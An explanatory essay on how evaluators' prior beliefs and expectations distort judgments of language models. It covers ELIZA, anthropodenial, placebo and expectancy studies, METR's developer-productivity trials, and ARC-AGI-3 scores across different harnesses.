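# How Prior Beliefs Lead People to Overrate and Underrate Language Models, and How to Test More Fairly

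## What it means to misjudge a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and, increasingly, on images and other material. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Most models in public use are trained further on sample instructions and on human ratings of their answers, and people use them through products that add search, stored notes and filters, as Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The prompt is the text that a user or product feeds to the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another or with humans.

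An evaluator is anyone who judges what a model can do, such as a researcher running a benchmark, a journalist trying out a chatbot, or a manager deciding whether to buy one. Evaluators sometimes credit a model with a capability it lacks (over-attribution) or deny it one that it has (under-attribution). Their prior beliefs contribute to both errors.

Language models are hard to judge because their abilities do not line up the way human abilities do. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives counting objects and reasoning about physical space as examples. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness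 Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the expert human average on a mathematics competition and one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both.

People misjudge language models partly because what feels easy to a person may be hard for a model. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recalls the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that seeing and moving feel easy to humans only because a billion years of evolution shaped those abilities. How hard a task is for a model depends on other things, including how common the right answer is as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple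 cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason in writing before they answer do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

Nobody can yet fully describe where a large model's gaps in competence are, but small models offer some insight. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task whose parts the researchers knew exactly. The networks' predictions were nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, but on specially constructed inputs their probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only ordinary inputs would have missed these errors.

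### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished what people do on a test from what they can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt this distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite knowing the material because of panic. The definitions do not require a model to have knowledge or anxiety in the human sense.

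An evaluator sees whether the model passed or failed a test and has to infer whether it has the competence being tested. The model can pass or fail with or without that competence, and in each of these four cases the evaluator can accept the result at face value or discount it.

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence present** | Accepting the result is correct; discounting it is under-attribution | Accepting the result is under-attribution; discounting it is correct |
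| **Competence absent** | Accepting the result is over-attribution; discounting it is correct | Accepting the result is correct; discounting it is over-attribution |

BERT, a language model from 2018, closely resembles the cheating student. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report that BERT came near human scores on a benchmark of argument comprehension. One item argued that felons should be able to vote, and BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. A research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

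Like an anxious student, a model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A child may fail it because the question is confusingly worded. A model without instruction training may assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one, but still fail because it can't reply in the required format.

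Discounting test results can also lead to mistakes. A skeptic may dismiss a real success because the model solved the task differently from how a person would, which Millière and Rathkopf class as a form of anthropocentric bias. An enthusiast may blame every failure on a badly written prompt. Evaluators therefore shouldn't trust or distrust test results as a general rule, and a single pass or fail is weak evidence. Millière and Rathkopf also complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence to question both successes and failures in people, but almost only successes in language models.

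### Why having a prior is not a fault

An evaluator prior is an evaluator's estimate, before seeing a given piece of evidence, of how likely a model is to have some capability. An enthusiast has a high prior and a skeptic has a low one. These labels apply to one capability at a time, so the same person can be an enthusiast about translation and a skeptic about legal reasoning.

Nobody can interpret a test result without some prior belief, and a strong one can be justified. Bowman (2021) mostly criticizes excessive pessimism in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, but still calls it rational to be extremely skeptical of new benchmark records when past records have usually ended in disappointment.

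Suppose a competent model would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and an incompetent one would pass 30% of the time by exploiting shortcuts. If a model passes, a skeptic who first thought it had a 20% chance of being competent should raise that estimate to about 43%, and an enthusiast who started at 80% should raise theirs to about 92%. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

The skeptic goes wrong if, after seeing the pass, they decide that an incompetent model would also have passed nine times in ten. The result then provides no information, and the skeptic stays at 20%. An enthusiast can make the same mistake with a failure. Under the original assumptions, a fail should lower the enthusiast's estimate from 80% to about 36%, but it stays at 80% if they decide afterwards that the test was so badly worded that competent models would fail it as often as incompetent ones.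 Selecting the evidence has much the same effect at an earlier stage, because someone who collects only blunders, or only triumphs, has largely decided on a verdict before weighing the evidence.

Some tests are leaky or badly worded, and evaluators should be free to say so, but they should test the objection. The researchers who suspected that BERT was using shortcuts changed the items and ran the test again. BERT could have kept its score, which would have counted against their suspicion. The primatologist Frans de Waal recommended using hunches the same way in animal research. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), he describes observers who begin to suspect that chimpanzees give false alarms to deceive one another. With that suspicion, they can work out what would demonstrate deception and then look for it.

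### The warning against overrating

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* counts it as the first chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked in order to dispel the magic. It scanned each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them according to a template, and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you", and the same rule worked with any word in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

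ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose deliberately. If a patient mentions a long boat ride, a therapist can reply "Tell me about boats", and the patient will assume that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users assumed the same of the program. Weizenbaum wrote that the background knowledge and insight they perceived in it were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". The tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that shows even slight hints of humanlike language is now called the Eliza effect. It is a case of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something without enough evidence.

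Ten years later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott applied the warning to researchers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they have. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

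Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks. A high score on a benchmark with "Reading Comprehension" in its title easily leads to headlines saying that computers read better than people, even though the test covers only a narrow version of reading and may contain shortcuts. The G0034 exercise works here too, because someone who read "The model scored 90% on dataset G0034" would probably ask what is in the dataset.

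### The warning against underrating

The opposite warning came from the study of animals, where de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to humanlike characteristics in other animals, or to animal-like ones in ourselves. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago. In 1996 she picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she acted from a confused maternal instinct, and pointed out that humans had raised her and trained her in parenting with a stuffed toy. De Waal replied that nobody analyzes the upbringing of a person who rescues an injured dog.

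De Waal's argument rests partly on evolution: closely related species that behave alike probably have similar minds. Language models share no such ancestry with us, so that part of his argument does not apply to them, though his objection to the double standard still does. Van Duijn and colleagues treat anthropodenial and anthropomorphism as opposite errors in judging models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the related fault of comparing nonhumans with an inflated picture of human competence, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to language models.

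Bowman made this complaint about language research itself, calling the problem "underclaiming". The main charge is that researchers rely on outdated evidence. A well-known 2017 experiment added distracting sentences to a reading benchmark and fooled the best systems of the time. Later papers cited the result as if it described current systems, but by 2019 a newer model had raised the score on one version of the test from 39 to 69, cutting errors by about half. Bowman also randomly sampled ten of the papers analyzing pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar count at a later conference found a gap of two years. Even two years is a long gap, because a single model generation can lift a score from below the human average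 to above it, as happened with Gemini on the visual puzzles.

In other cases, papers cited sound results as showing more than they did. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world, but the argument can't be used to predict how well a model will translate or summarize, and some papers cited it as if it could. Some test sets also contain only questions chosen because a particular model gets them wrong. That model scores zero by construction, so its score cannot measure its ability.

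As a remedy, Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure state which kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes, arguing that researchers tend to retest successes on each new generation of models but seldom retest failures. This is a good reason to apply the rule to old failures, but a weaker reason to exempt successes that were never genuine, which were McDermott's concern.

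### What the errors cost

Over-attribution leads people to deploy systems for work the systems cannot do. Bowman warns that it encourages reckless use where mistakes do serious harm. The harm can also be hard to notice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that appeared similar. A consultant who generalized from the successes would have used AI on tasks where it made the results worse.

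Underrating language models wastes useful tools, and Bowman warns that it can also undermine critics who hope to discourage harmful uses by stressing a system's limits. An operator who can see that the system does its job has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it does not understand language. The operator will then be less inclined to listen when the same researchers correctly report that the system is biased against some of the people it affects.

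Sweeping denials also appear in rules. Lin quotes policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, current in April 2026, which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this wording treats creativity as all or nothing, when an editor needs to know how reliably a given system does a given task.

Overrating AI has led to cuts in research funding. Mitchell traces a cycle of bold forecasts, disappointment and collapses known as AI winters. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a machine able to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the 1970s, after two damning government reviews, funding for the field fell sharply in Britain and the United States. A second winter followed in the late 1980s, and Mitchell, who finished a doctorate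 in 1990, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications. Underrating wastes a field's effort, because its members work on problems that newer systems no longer have, and it damages the field's credibility when outsiders notice.

Overrating and underrating models can both lead to bad safety decisions. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, cautions policymakers that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Bowman makes a similar case about research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, arguing that an honest account of what models can already do is needed both to prepare for the risks if the concerns are valid and to correct the concerns if they are mistaken.

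Which error is worse depends on the decision. Missing a capability is the greater danger when someone is checking whether a model could help build a weapon, while crediting the model with a capability it lacks is the greater danger when a hospital wants it to prescribe drugs unsupervised. It is therefore reasonable to add safeguards against weapons misuse on weaker evidence than the hospital would accept before going ahead. But nobody should raise or lower their estimate of what the model can do because one of the mistakes would do more harm.

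## How expectations affect what people report about a model

Evaluators often estimate what a model can do from their own experience of using it, but their expectations can affect which tasks they give it, how they work with it and how they rate it.

Psychologists ran into this problem in animal research. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve students five rats each to train in a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and the other half that theirs were "maze-dull", but the rats were ordinary and had been assigned at random. The supposedly bright rats still did better. This is the classic case of an experimenter expectancy effect, in which a researcher's expectations affect the data. The students may not have misread anything, because their expectations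 could have changed how the rats behaved. Students with the supposedly bright rats reported handling them more, and more gently, which may have helped the rats learn.

### The same model with different descriptions

A language model's output depends on what the person types. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested whether a description of a chatbot could by itself change a conversation with it. They told one group of participants that a chatbot for mental health support cared about its users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group then talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. After about half an hour, the 310 participants rated the chatbot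 and said whether they would recommend it to a friend.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told that a chatbot was caring came to see it as empathetic, and 79% of those told that it had no motives saw it as neutral, but only 44% of those told that it was malicious believed it. Ruby Liu, a lead author, suggests that the warning prompted people to form their own opinion. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice higher.

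The conversations diverged more as they went on. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer, while suspicion had the opposite effect. The descriptions of the chatbot mattered more with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, plausibly because GPT-3 composes each reply from the whole conversation, while ELIZA fills in stock phrases. If a chatbot seems cold or evasive in a transcript, that is therefore partly a result of what the user wrote.

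A chatbot's ability is easier to measure than its motives. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first read a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third read about the model they would actually use, a third about a stronger one and a third about a weaker one. They then worked with their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

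People who expected a model stronger than the one they were given rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, while people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Both groups' views became more accurate after the three tasks, but a gap remained. Frequent chatbot users were as susceptible to this effect as people who rarely used chatbots. A favorable report is weak evidence of a model's ability if the user would have said much the same about a weaker model advertised the same way.

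Morabito and colleagues also looked at what made people change their minds about the model. The quality of the work people had produced with it did not predict a change. People thought better of the model if it had met or exceeded their expectations, and if they had become more confident about working with it. The link with expectations is not very surprising, since saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it rose. The lack of a link with quality is more informative, because it means that users can come to think better of a model because someone introduced it modestly.

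As with the mental health chatbot, the descriptions changed how people worked. When inventing phrases, participants who expected a strong model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and submitted text closer to the model's wording than participants who expected a weak model, who contributed more themselves. The quality of the results depended on which model participants actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. GPT-5 scored the results, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.30), though the raters agreed no better with one another. The study could therefore have missed a small effect on quality.

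Morabito and colleagues conclude that public leaderboards based on users' preferences measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Their evidence supports this for ratings of models that users can identify. The conclusion is less clear for leaderboards that hide the models' names until after the vote, because expectations can then affect the vote only if people recognize a model's style.

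### Placebo studies of AI

Placebo experiments go further by removing the AI. In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, which can make patients feel better because they expect it to. If people report that an AI helped them when none was running, something else must have caused the benefit.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two such experiments with word puzzles. In the second, 75 people solved one set of 40 puzzles without help and another set while believing that an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved 61% of the puzzles in both conditions, but afterwards still rated their performance with the AI as better.

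The first experiment, which put different people in each condition, had more mixed results. A story about an AI that responded to mistakes raised both expectations and later self-ratings, while the webcam story had no significant effect on either. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved. In both experiments, people with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles. This correlation may mean that belief helps some people, or it may mean that confident people had good reason to be confident.

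In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower people's expectations of an AI system that did not exist. They told some of their 64 participants that the system had made previous users perform worse and feel more stressed, and told the others that it had helped. Participants then identified letters that flashed briefly on a screen. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both responded slightly faster when they believed it was on, taking 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611. Practice had a larger effect, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the session.

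In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to all 90 participants, who still expected the AI to make them faster. Half of them had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue, and this half was less optimistic. Some of the optimism therefore came from people who had not taken in the description.

Negative descriptions can lower expectations, however. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who read about an older, weaker model expected less of it. People may find low scores for a named model easier to believe than a general claim that AI makes people worse at a task.

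The evidence is also mixed on whether a placebo effect lasts once people use a system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click a series of targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of the three rounds, the researchers pretended that AI was improving the mouse's movements. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but the students clicked no faster or more accurately. Unlike the puzzle solvers, they did not rate their performance higher afterwards, and their ratings of workload and usability did not improve either. With only 28 participants, the study could have missed small effects.

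In interviews, though, many of the students said the supposed AI had helped, and some described the mouse as "smoother" or "faster". None suspected a trick. Their expectations no longer showed in the questionnaires but still showed in their casual remarks, which resemble what people post online after trying a new model.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

These laboratory tasks were short and artificial. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI systems, studied the same gap between belief and measurement in professional work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 software developers who had contributed to their large projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and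 forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their working time and usually recorded their screens. METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the outcome, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

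| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less time |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less time |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less time |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% less time |
| Measured effect | 19% more time |

METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The true slowdown could have been slight, but even 2% more time is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

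The developers logged the measured times themselves and still came away with the wrong overall impression. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with and without AI), so they knew which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why slower work felt faster. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort contributed to the slowdown.

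The researchers found a similar slowdown among the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before. This is some evidence against an enthusiast's possible objection that the developers did not know how to use the tools, though the trial was too small for such comparisons to be conclusive. The researchers also warned against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which left less room for AI to help than a new or unfamiliar project would.

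### Why the slowdown is out of date

The 2025 result no longer describes how AI affects developers' speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so neither result establishes a speedup on its own.

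Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made refusals more likely. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

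The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most. METR concludes that the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates. This assumes that developers have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial their expectations were wrong on average. METR's conversations with participants also pointed to a larger speedup, but METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers now worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) was running.

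METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which all the participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. However, the pilot only compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI at all.

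When people are asked how much AI helps them, their answers can depend on whether the question is about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording. Both kinds of answer could be honest, because someone can use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even though the dashboard adds little to the project.

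METR had reasons to distrust the largest claims. Seven respondents estimated the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate, because they knew that developers had misjudged their own speed in the first trial. But METR acknowledges that its employees may have given that trial too much weight. A surprising result can itself become a prior, and someone who learned in 2025 that AI slows developers down may underrate tools that now speed them up.

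### Simple tasks and the cost of asking

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on everyday requests. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 people in total, on tasks that take less than five minutes. Some tasks were as simple as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long tasks would take, and others did the tasks either alone or with a chatbot.

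| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

Predictions for unaided work were nearly accurate, but work with AI took twice as long as predicted. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, and it saved 7.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Because different people made the predictions and did the work, the results measure only the average error.

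Participants using AI spent most of their time communicating with it. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than waiting for the answer and reading it. The participants may have been right that the chatbot could do the task quickly, but left out the time they would need to write the prompt. People can therefore overestimate the time a model saves without overestimating what it can do. The time spent prompting matters less as tasks get longer, because a minute spent on a prompt is trivial if the model then does a day's work.

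People correctly expected AI to make the work easier, but they overestimated by how much. They predicted that mental effort would fall by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and it fell by 0.62. As with the developers, the lower effort may have made the work seem to take less time.

Experience did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without it, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster for them. The experiment was a single short session, so it can't show the effects of months of use. But it gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of time saved just because they use AI a lot.

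### Checking an impression against a record

An evaluator can check their impressions with a small version of METR's first trial. Suppose an editor believes a model halves the time it takes to summarize a report. The editor lists the next 20 reports and writes down how long they expect each summary to take with and without the model. The list should include reports the editor would hate to summarize by hand, since leaving them out would repeat the problem in METR's second trial. The editor then flips a coin for each report to decide whether to use the model.

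The editor should time each summary from opening the report to finishing, including time spent writing prompts and correcting mistakes. They should record each time immediately and compare the times only at the end. If quality also matters, a colleague who doesn't know which summaries involved the model can score them.

A skeptic who expects the model to get figures wrong can use the same method by predicting how many of its summaries will contain a wrong figure, deciding what counts as wrong, and then checking. Writing down predictions, methods and decision rules before seeing the data is called preregistration. Even an informal version makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

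Twenty reports are enough to reveal a large error but not to settle a small one. Even with 246 tasks, METR's interval ranged from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. If the editor's summaries take about as long with the model as without it, the model probably doesn't halve the time, but it could still save 10%. The result also applies only to that model and that kind of work.

The editor should repeat the comparison when a much better model comes out, as METR did. By then the editor may be unwilling to write any summaries by hand. If so, the editor can flip the coin to choose between the old model and the new one.

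## Stating the claim and the expectation before testing

If an editor believes that a model halves the time it takes to write a summary, timing the work can show whether they are wrong. Most claims about language models are vaguer. "It can reason" and "it can't plan" don't specify a task, a model or a success rate, so an enthusiast can treat any success as confirmation, and a skeptic can do the same with any failure. Before testing such a claim, an evaluator has to decide what result would count against it and write down how strongly they believe it.

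### Four meanings of "it can"

Suppose a hospital manager asks whether a model can plan, and wants it to draw up weekly rotas for twelve nurses. A valid rota covers every shift and breaks none of the rules on rest and leave. "It can plan" could then mean any of these things:

| Claim | Applied to the rotas | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes succeeds | At least one attempt in 20 is valid | No valid rota in many attempts |
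| It succeeds reliably | At least 90% of attempts are valid | A success rate well below 90% |
| It succeeds under stated conditions | At least 90% are valid if the model can run code to check its work | A low success rate even with code |
| It succeeds the way people do | It works through the rota by the same steps as an experienced manager | Success by quite different steps, or mistakes no manager would make |

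"It can't plan" is just as ambiguous. A single valid rota refutes the claim if it means that the model never succeeds, but not if it means that the model is unreliable. If the model fails without code, that is weak evidence about how well it plans with code. Even a perfect success rate wouldn't establish that the model plans the way people do.

Many arguments about models shift from one of these claims to another. An enthusiast posts one impressive plan, and readers conclude that the model plans well in general. A skeptic says that the model can't plan, meaning that its method is nothing like human planning, and a manager takes this as a forecast that the rotas will be wrong. Bowman objected to this kind of shift in papers that used an argument over meaning to dismiss practical abilities.

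### What repeated tries can show

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and one try has no effect on the next. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. An enthusiast who runs the task 20 times will probably see a success, while a skeptic who runs it once will probably see a failure. The enthusiast can then correctly say that the model can do the task, and the skeptic can correctly say that it usually can't.

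The same arithmetic can make a good model look bad. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, someone who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. A screenshot of a success or failure is weak evidence unless the person who posted it also says how many tries it took.

Whether a 10% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can recognize a success. A computer can check a rota against the rules, so the hospital manager could ask for 20 and keep a valid one. A patient who asks 20 times about a drug dose can't pick out the right answer this way, so they need a model that is right nearly every time.

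An evaluator should also record results task by task, because an average can hide differences between tasks. A model that always solves one rota in ten and never solves the other nine averages 10%, but rerunning the nine it fails won't help. Twenty failures in a row on one task are not enough to establish that a model can't do it, because a model with a 10% success rate on that task will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

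### Naming the model, the date and the setup

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how quickly an undated claim can become false. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by acting and watching what changes.

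A low score on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't always mean that the model solved almost nothing. The score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that takes 100 actions to finish a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1% for that level. A model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%.

| Model and month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
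|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | – |

"Frontier models can't do ARC-AGI-3" was a fair summary in March, when the most advanced models scored under 1%. By November it was false. The claim needed a date, even though it covered a whole class of models, because anyone repeating it in the autumn would have been describing systems two or three generations old.

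The setup matters as much as the date. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. This change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports gaps of 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly 48 for Gemini 4 Argon.

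The claim may need to specify the reasoning effort as well as the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize set, and the lowest score did not come from the lowest setting. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Numbers from different setups are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" in a sentence that doesn't name the setup. Comparing that figure with July's 7.8% gives a jump of 92 points. On the standard setup the jump was 55 points, which is still enormous. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day.

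The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 need the same care. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% on the standard setup, while Faisal gives 81.2%. An ARC Prize results list gives 97.72%, presumably from an adapted setup.

The widest spread in scores came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. It scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% with a harness that had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it. They reran, at a higher effort setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This is good evidence that the model can succeed with that harness and a second chance, but weaker evidence that it succeeds reliably on the first run.

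ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as answering separate questions: how models compare through the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. None of these scores is the model's true ability. A buyer who will use the developer's own product probably cares more about the adapted score, while someone comparing developers may prefer the standard one. Neither setup is evidence that a model solves the games the way people do. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, tools that the human participants lacked.

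### When it is fair to move the goalposts

People who set a standard, then ask for something harder once a model meets it, get accused of moving the goalposts. The first ARC-AGI benchmark is a natural example. François Chollet designed it to measure general intelligence, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on it at the end of 2024. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle says that o3 is not AGI (artificial general intelligence), questioned whether the benchmark was a suitable measure of intelligence and proposed another.

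An objection to a test can be correct even if a model's success prompted it, though the timing looks suspicious. A fair check is to apply the objection to earlier results. If a benchmark is a poor measure of intelligence, then earlier models' low scores on it were poor evidence that they lacked intelligence. Critics have revised their standard fairly if they accept this, but not if they keep citing the old failures while dismissing the new success.

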